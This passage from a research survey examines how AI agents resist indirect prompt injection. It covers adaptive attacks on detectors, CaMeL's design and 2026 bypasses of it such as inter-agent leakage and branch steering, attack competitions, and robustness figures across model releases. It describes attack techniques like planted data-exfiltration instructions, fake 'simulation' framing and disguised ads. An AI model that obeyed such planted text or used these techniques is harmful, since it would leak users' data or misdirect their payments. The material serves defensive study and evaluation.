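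The competition shows that people can beat these defences, but it is a poor measure of how much protection each one gives. It tested each defence on only one pair of user task and attacker goal. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent, 23.8% of submissions succeeded against PromptGuard, compared with 9.3% with no defence. This is probably because the two challenges attracted people with different skills, or because people reused texts that had already worked, rather than because PromptGuard made the agent weaker.

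### Why training on a fixed set of attacks fails

MetaSecAlign, StruQ and Circuit Breakers all train a model on attacks collected or generated in advance. If D is that collection and L(θ, a) is a loss that is high when attack a succeeds against a model with weights θ, training looks for the weights that give

the minimum over θ of the average of L(θ, a) for a in D

The attacker can write texts outside D, and a defence's average result on D is weak evidence of how it will handle them. Nasr and colleagues point out that overfitting matters more in security than in most uses of machine learning. A translation model that handles only familiar sentences is still somewhat useful, but an attacker will look for inputs that are unfamiliar to the defence.

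The alternative is to train against the worst attack available at each stage:

the minimum over θ of the maximum of L(θ, a) for a in A

Here A is the set of texts the attacker is allowed to write. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for language, so the developer approximates it with an attack program, in a repeated cycle of attack and training like those in the fifth section. According to Nasr and colleagues, only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness in image recognition, and only against the kinds of attack that the program searched.

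That restriction is serious for agents, because an attack program tries only a small part of what a person might write. DataSentinel was trained against a simulated attacker and still failed against a different one. CoER gave much less protection against an unfamiliar attacker than against its own. Optimising attacks during training is better than using a fixed list, but the resulting defence still needs to be tested by an attacker that was not part of the training.

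### What a broken defence is still worth

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets, but their query counts suggest that successful attacks often took little work. When the search succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically needed 13 queries with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting, 20 with MELON and 46 with PIGuard. An outsider who plants an email in a stranger's inbox cannot watch the agent or read a detector's score after each try, but could practise first if they had an account on the same product.

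The results are not a ranking of the defences, because the team chose the attack it expected to work best on each one, and the benchmarks and models differ. For example, the rates of 71% for PIGuard and 100% for Circuit Breakers come from different tasks with different definitions of success.

A defence that fails against attackers who adapt to it may still stop unskilled ones. PIGuard and MELON both cut the stock message's success rate on Gemini from 30% to zero, and Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors can be a useful part of a larger system. But a detector's good score on old attacks is not a sound reason for an owner to give an agent more authority. The same caution applies to TrajGuard, which Zhu and Yang did not test against an attacker who knew about its gates.

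### Defences that limit actions whatever the text says

The defences above all depend on a model to recognise or resist hostile text. Other designs use ordinary program code to restrict what can happen when the model fails. *CARI* (2026), a paper on attacks against coding agents, lists several. FIDES and Prompt Flow Integrity label data by how much the system trusts its source and check the labels before the agent acts. Progent lets the owner write rules for each tool. IsolateGPT runs untrusted add-ons in separate environments. NVIDIA's recommended controls on credentials, files and network connections follow the same principle.

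Nasr and colleagues did not attack designs in which the agent fixes its plan before it reads any outside text. They explain that planted text could not succeed in most of their test cases because it arrives too late to change the plan. They add that such designs suit a limited range of tasks, and recommend testing them on tasks where the plan depends on outside data. Five members of the team had also worked on CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, so the decision to leave it out was not independent.

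### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti, the first author of the AgentDojo paper, published CaMeL with another group of researchers in March 2025. The name is short for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in 2023, in which one language model plans and a second reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe its parts. Applied to the banking assistant, they would work as follows:

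1. The planning model receives the customer's request to pay the bill and the descriptions of the tools. It never sees the bill. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that opens the file, has the account number and amount extracted, and makes one payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs this program line by line. It opens the file and stores the contents as a variable.
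3. A second, quarantined model reads the contents and returns the account number and the amount. It has no tools, so it cannot act on any instruction in the file.
4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags.
5. Before every tool call, the interpreter compares the tags of the arguments with the owner's policy, and blocks the call if the policy forbids it.

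The planted lines might tell the assistant to send the customer's bank statements to a stranger, but the program contains no step that sends statements, and nothing in the file can add one. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity. It does not depend on how persuasive the planted text is, so rewording the text does not help an attacker.

The planted lines can still change a value. They might cause the quarantined model to return the thief's account number instead of the electricity company's, and the program would then make the one payment it planned, but to the wrong account. Only the policy in step 5 can prevent this, for instance by refusing any account number that came from a file and is not on the customer's list of payees. Someone has to write that policy, and a strict one would block payment of genuine bills from new companies.

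Network limits cannot replace CaMeL's tags, which let it distinguish data by source at each call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email. An injected instruction could still send private data out in a plausible message, because the sandbox does not track where the data came from.

### What CaMeL costs in ordinary work

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks with comparable performance on ordinary tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues later found a larger drop in performance on harder work, testing CaMeL on 112 professional tasks from AssetOpsBench in which one agent delegates to four specialists. When every agent ran CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by an average of 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and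 Claude Fable 5.

Much of the difficulty comes from planning without seeing the data. An ordinary agent can open a file and see how the information is arranged before deciding what to do, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles a tool's output before the tool has run. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to add a full description of each tool's output format to get reasonable results. The loss in performance tends to be smaller for more capable models, which probably write better programs.

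The problem is worse for agents that control a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the planner write a program with branches for everything that might appear, such as a login page or a cookie notice. These programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. On the OSWorld benchmark, the design kept at most 57% of the performance of the leading models, although some small open models did better with it than without it.

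Some tasks do not fit CaMeL's design. If a customer asks the assistant to carry out the steps in an email from the accountant, the plan is in untrusted text, so CaMeL's planner would have to write the program without access to the steps.

### Attempts to break CaMeL in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues bypassed CaMeL in systems where agents give each other tasks. They built a system of three CaMeL agents based on GPT-5.2. A coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, had the quarantined model summarise them, and asked a messaging agent to send the summary to a colleague. The attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

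The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator included the summary in its message to the messaging agent, and an agent treats the message it receives as its user's request. The messaging agent's planner therefore treated the planted instruction as trusted and added a step to email the attacker. The system leaked the data even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

The team constructed this example and does not report how often it works. To measure the problem more broadly, they split AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attacked cases on each of five models. Attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. Every success against CaMeL came from text that had passed from one agent to another in this way.

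The repair gives each agent separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the receiving planner cannot see the data channel's contents. Attack success fell to zero, with an extra loss of 3.2 points on AssetOpsBench. The attacks came from AgentDojo and did not adapt to the repair, so this result is weak evidence by itself. The stronger argument for the repair is that the interpreter blocks the route all the successful attacks had used.

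Foerster and colleagues attacked the decisions inside a plan, a method they call branch steering. In their example, the planner includes a branch to close a cookie notice in case a website shows one. The attacker buys an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. The quarantined model identifies it as a notice, and the program clicks on it, which opens the attacker's site. Control-flow integrity holds because the planner wrote every step. A policy is little help because a click, unlike a payment, has no fixed meaning that the interpreter could check. The team also used gradients to make small changes to the pixels of advertisements, which caused the quarantined model to choose the wrong place to click.

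A third weakness is in the tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a mathematical analysis of information flow in agents, identifies a leak when a program changes a variable only under some condition. Suppose the program sets a note to "small", then changes it to "large" if a confidential bill is over £1,000. If it is, CaMeL marks the note as derived from confidential data. Otherwise, the program never runs the line that changes the note, so the note keeps its non-confidential tag, but anyone who reads it still learns that the bill is not over £1,000. *Operationalizing CaMeL* raises the related concern that Python's flexible features make it hard to prove in advance where information can go.

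Peters-Gill and Foerster both ran CaMeL without any policies on data. Peters-Gill and colleagues reasoned that any choice of policies would have been arbitrary, and a failure of control-flow integrity was enough to prove their point. Their results therefore show how well CaMeL protects the plan, not how well a carefully configured system would perform. With good policies, CaMeL might have blocked the email of applicant data, since the recipient had no right to read it. Control-flow integrity also does not protect a user from false information. If a hotel owner plants a lie in a database, as in the travel assistant example from the first section, CaMeL's quarantined model can repeat it in an answer without breaking any rule.

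These attacks are narrower than the ones that defeated the detectors. The attacker needs a second agent that treats text as instructions, a suitable branch in the plan, or a value that no policy checks, so rewording a planted instruction is not enough. An owner who can list these weaknesses can work on them one at a time.

### The case for monitoring the whole system

In *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (February 2026) argue that red teaming is necessary but cannot keep up with attackers on its own. A red team works for a limited period and tries the attacks its members can think of at the time. The system then runs for months while outsiders invent new methods, and the owner may change its tools, documents or model. They want owners to prepare for successful attacks as a normal part of running such a system.

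A runtime defence, such as a detector or a check on tool calls, usually examines one input, one output or a short series of actions. It may miss an attack that is visible only across several stages, as when an agent saves a false note in one session and acts on it in another.

One proposal is to record evidence at every stage, from the user's request to the final answer, and to link the records so that an investigator can trace a harmful action to its source. For a banking assistant that makes a payment, the log would show which file supplied the account number, whether that file had changed recently, how the amount compares with past payments, and whether the customer approved it. After an alert, the assistant's owner could disable the payment tool, remove the file and search for other customers whose assistants had read it. Testers could also use the real attacks found in the records in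 their next round of tests.

Zhang and colleagues argue for a system and list what it should record, but they did not build it or measure how many attacks it would catch. Several of the signals they suggest, such as commanding phrases in retrieved text, are the kind that adaptive attackers have learned to avoid. Records of what the agent did are harder to disguise, because the attacker needs the payment to happen. Zhang and colleagues also expect false alarms, and delays if a language model has to inspect every step. They propose running fixed checks that take little compute on everything and using a language model only for doubtful cases.

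Monitoring can also come too late. An alert raised after the bank has sent a customer's money helps protect the next customer, but it may not recover the first payment. For irreversible actions, the owner still needs a limit or an approval step before the action happens.

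## Attack competitions and results across model releases

In most of the tests so far, one team attacked one version of an agent. These tests show whether the agent resists the attacks used at the time, but not how long its resistance will last. Public competitions test many models at once against hundreds of attackers. System cards, the safety documents that developers publish with new models, report results for successive releases.

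### The 2025 competition

The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition from 8 March to 6 April 2025, sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people attempted about 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models, for $171,800 in prizes. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools and rules for the agent to follow. In one, the agent was a clerk with access to 100 patients' medical records, and the participant had to make it hand over another person's records. Participants attacked through the chat or text planted for the agent to read, without knowing which model they faced.

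More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, about 3.4% of the total, and at least one attack succeeded against every model on every target behaviour. The paper gives a higher overall attack success rate, 12.7%, apparently because it divides by user sessions, which may contain several attempts. By that measure, planted text succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct requests 5.7%.

Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark called Agent Red Teaming (ART) and ran it on 19 models. A single attack worked in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, depending on the model. With ten attacks per scenario, at least one worked in nearly every scenario on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the competition.

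### A competition limited to planted text

A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, after removing duplicates. Of these attempts, 8,648 (about 3.2%) succeeded.

The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and control of a computer through its screen. In most of them, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Nasr and colleagues instead required in their competition that the agent also complete the user's task, so the two competitions' success rates are not comparable.

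The test was grey-box. Participants saw the conversation up to the point of attack, the tools the agent had used and the exact action they had to cause. They could plant only one text per attempt and could not follow it up. Dziemian and colleagues asked vendors to switch off their filters, so the results are for models without those runtime defences.

Attacks succeeded most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5% of attempts) and least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5%). Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus 4.5 in 13 of them. Anthropic, which makes Opus 4.5, proposed the competition and advised on its design. Participants could not see the models' names, which limits the effect Anthropic's involvement could have had. Gray Swan found no clear link between the attack success rate against a model and the number of people who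 attacked it.

On every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants did not run out of working attacks, even on Opus 4.5. However, these results mostly reflect a small group, because the 50 most active people accounted for about 88% of both attempts and successes.

### Attacks that work on several models

Dziemian and colleagues picked 2,679 successful attacks and replayed them on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL, however, never succeeded on Opus 4.5 and succeeded 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. ART's developers had seen the same pattern in 2025 and also found that models from the same company tend to share weaknesses.

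Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks that work on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions. The choice of scenarios may also have contributed, because the attacks from Opus 4.5 came only from the minority of scenarios in which it had failed, and those may have been easier to attack on every model. Replaying attacks from the same scenarios for each source model would separate the two explanations.

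Successful attacks did not always work again on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeats succeeded at least half the time, but up to half may have failed. If a developer replays an old attack once after a repair and it fails, that is therefore only weak evidence that the repair worked.

Some methods spread widely with almost no change. One group of 63 nearly identical texts, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Imitating the agent's reasoning was already common in the 2025 competition. In the later competition, it had the highest success rate of 27 strategies, at 4.3%. OpenAI's GPT-Red also learned this method.

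Chen and colleagues built IterInject's starting texts from those 27 competition strategies and tested them on newer models. InjecAgent's own wording never got Qwen3.5-27B to take the single harmful actions in the benchmark. With the starting texts as disguises, the attacks succeeded in 24.2% of cases, before IterInject had refined the texts. A strategy can therefore still work after developers replace the models it was first tried on.

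### Why repeated attempts matter

The first section's calculation for ten attempts works for any number n of independent attempts. If each succeeds with probability p, the probability of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attack has an independent 1% chance of succeeding, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once.

Real attempts are not independent, because attempts on the same scenario share its difficulty. Suppose attacks always succeed in one scenario out of a hundred and always fail in the other 99. The average success rate is 1%, but a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen scenario have only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 63% if the attempts were independent. Learning can raise the chance of success, since an attacker who sees how one text failed can write a better one.

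The table compares the formula with results measured without added safeguards, although GPT-5.6 Sol's public service may have included some. The Decoder reported the figures for Opus 4.5, and VentureBeat reported those for Opus 4.6. The rest come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | At least one success, if independent | At least one success, measured |
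|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, planted text | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7.1% |

Every measured figure is below the independent one, which suggests that uneven difficulty mattered more than learning in these tests. In the last row, the clearest case, about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5%. The overall average of 0.54% would understate the risk to an agent that does work similar to that scenario, and may overstate it for other agents.

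Still, repeated attempts raised the risk in every row. A single-attempt rate is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, and an owner cannot calculate one from the other using either the formula or the measured results.

### Results from one release to the next

The Opus 5 card and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) each compare a new model with an older one. In each row of the table below, both models faced the same test with the same number of attempts. IPI is a benchmark drawn from later rounds of the planted-text competition. Shade is an automated attacker made by Gray Swan. The Claude models ran without added safeguards and with extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts.

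| Test | What the percentage measures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPI, 1,130 attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | Opus 4.8: 5.5% | Opus 5: 2.0% |
| IPI, 1,130 attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.5: 20.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |
| IPI, 1,810 attacks | Chance of a success within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 27.0% | GPT-6 Astra: 8.5% |
| Shade, 40 coding scenarios | Share of attempts, 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8: 7.03% | Opus 5: 0.56% |
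| Shade, 14 computer-use scenarios | Share of attempts, 200 per scenario | Opus 4.8: 7.14% | Opus 5: 0.54% |
| Anthropic's browser test, 129 environments | Share of attempts, 10 per environment | Opus 4.8: 31.5% | Opus 5: 3.70% |
| GPT-Red, planted text | Share of attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol: 3.77% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.21% |

Most of the newer models were much more robust, but progress was uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly more robust than GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 5 had a browser attack success rate of 0.93%, lower than that of Opus 5, which Anthropic released later. Only 0.45% of the coding attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded, but 29.7% of the browser attacks did, so a model's robustness in one kind of work is weak evidence of its robustness in another.

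### Where the tests changed

Results are hard to compare over longer periods because developers keep replacing their tests. Anthropic used ART in its card for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, but had retired the benchmark by mid-2026 because several successive Claude models had scored perfectly or nearly so. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score for known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. OpenAI dropped that test from the Astra card because recent models had saturated it.

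Even tests of the same kind of work can differ greatly in difficulty. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February 2026. In the July coding test, the later Opus 4.8 failed at least once in 38 of 40 scenarios without extended thinking. The difference more likely reflects a harder test than such a steep decline in the model.

A weak test can also hide differences between models. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it described the model as broadly comparable to Opus 4.8 in resisting attacks on agents. In the July coding test, the attack success rate was about 15 times higher on Opus 4.8 than on Mythos 5.

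The IPI benchmark also changed. One set has 1,130 attacks from the first quarter of 2026, and a larger set adds attacks from April, for a total of 1,810. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 20.0% on the smaller set and 27.0% on the larger. The failure rates for Opus 5 (2.0%) and Astra (8.5%) come from different sets, so they do not show which model is more robust.

### A better model, a better defence or a familiar test

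A lower attack success rate can mean that the model itself has become more robust. The best evidence for this comes from running the same attacks on two models without safeguards, as Anthropic did in its browser test. The success rate fell from 31.5% to 3.70% between the two models, a drop that is too large to be chance and that runtime defences cannot explain.

However, the age of the attacks might explain part of such a fall. Shade's coding attacker trained against earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. The IPI attacks also came from a competition against other models, and Gray Swan's replays showed that attacks found on one model often fail on a more robust one. Participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro while creating the test, so Anthropic excludes it from direct comparison. The 2.0% therefore measures how well existing attacks carry over to Opus 5, and these may be easier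 to resist than attacks by people who target Opus 5 directly. Anthropic was still preparing a public bug bounty to test the model against such direct attacks when it published the card.

Testers have to run the same model with and without a runtime defence to measure its effect. Anthropic's auto mode checks tool results before the model acts on them and blocks dangerous tool calls. TrajGuard's gates work at the same two points. In the browser test, auto mode cut the success rate of attacks on Mythos 5 from 29.7% to zero, and cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 to one in 1,290 attempts.

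In the computer-use test, Anthropic used only the check on tool results, and it helped much less. The share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 4.8 fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight. The card does not report whether anyone revised the browser attacks to get past auto mode, and it does not report benign utility alongside these results.

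OpenAI describes the version of Astra in the IPI test as a checkpoint with safeguards enabled, and does not give a result without them. Some of the improvement from 27.0% to 8.5% may therefore come from the safeguards rather than the model.

A third possible cause is that the training resembled the test. OpenAI trained Astra with the GPT-Red method and also used GPT-Red's automated tests to evaluate it. The attack success rate on those tests fell to about one-eighteenth of its earlier level, while the rate for Gray Swan's attacks fell to about a third. The two measures count attempts differently, so the ratios are only roughly comparable, but the larger drop came on the test that resembled the training.

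Two tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders, so an owner choosing between them would reach opposite conclusions depending on the test. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives GPT-Red's success rates for planted text as 3.77% against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna, so Luna appears the most robust. On the IPI benchmark in Anthropic's card, Luna was the least robust, failing within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time, compared with 30.4% for Terra and 20.0% for Sol.

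Gray Swan gives each company the attack data for its own models and for open-weight models, to help the company improve its models. This is useful for security, but a later model may then have been trained on attacks much like those in the next test. Anthropic partly guards against this in the browser test by keeping the test's 129 environments out of training.

This problem affects static tests most. Chen and colleagues found that InjecAgent's original attacks succeeded in 0% to 3.6% of cases on four recent models, but in 33% to 90% after IterInject revised the attack texts.

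### Retesting the same agent months later

None of these sources reports a test that kept a deployed agent's model, tools and runtime defences fixed, then ran both old and newly developed attacks on it months later. Anthropic's later test of Opus 4.5 with its November 2025 safeguards comes closest, but Anthropic changed more than the attacks and did not report rerunning the old attacks under the new conditions.

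GPT-5.6 Sol's two IPI results, which rose from 20.0% to 27.0%, provide a second partial comparison. They suggest that a model can look weaker within months as attackers add new texts. But the larger set mixes old and new attacks, and OpenAI warns that its comparison figures may come from later versions of older models, so any of these changes could explain the rise.

Repeated competitions alone do not fill this gap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of the planted-text competition between the end of 2025 and August 2026. Gray Swan planned to use new scenarios and the latest models in each round, which keeps the attacks current but makes the results unsuitable for tracking one agent's resistance over time. The report also describes a three-week bug bounty against production agent harnesses, the programs that run the model and its tools in real products. If the organisers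 kept one of those products unchanged and tested it again in a later round, they could measure separately how well it still resists the old attacks and how quickly people find new ones.
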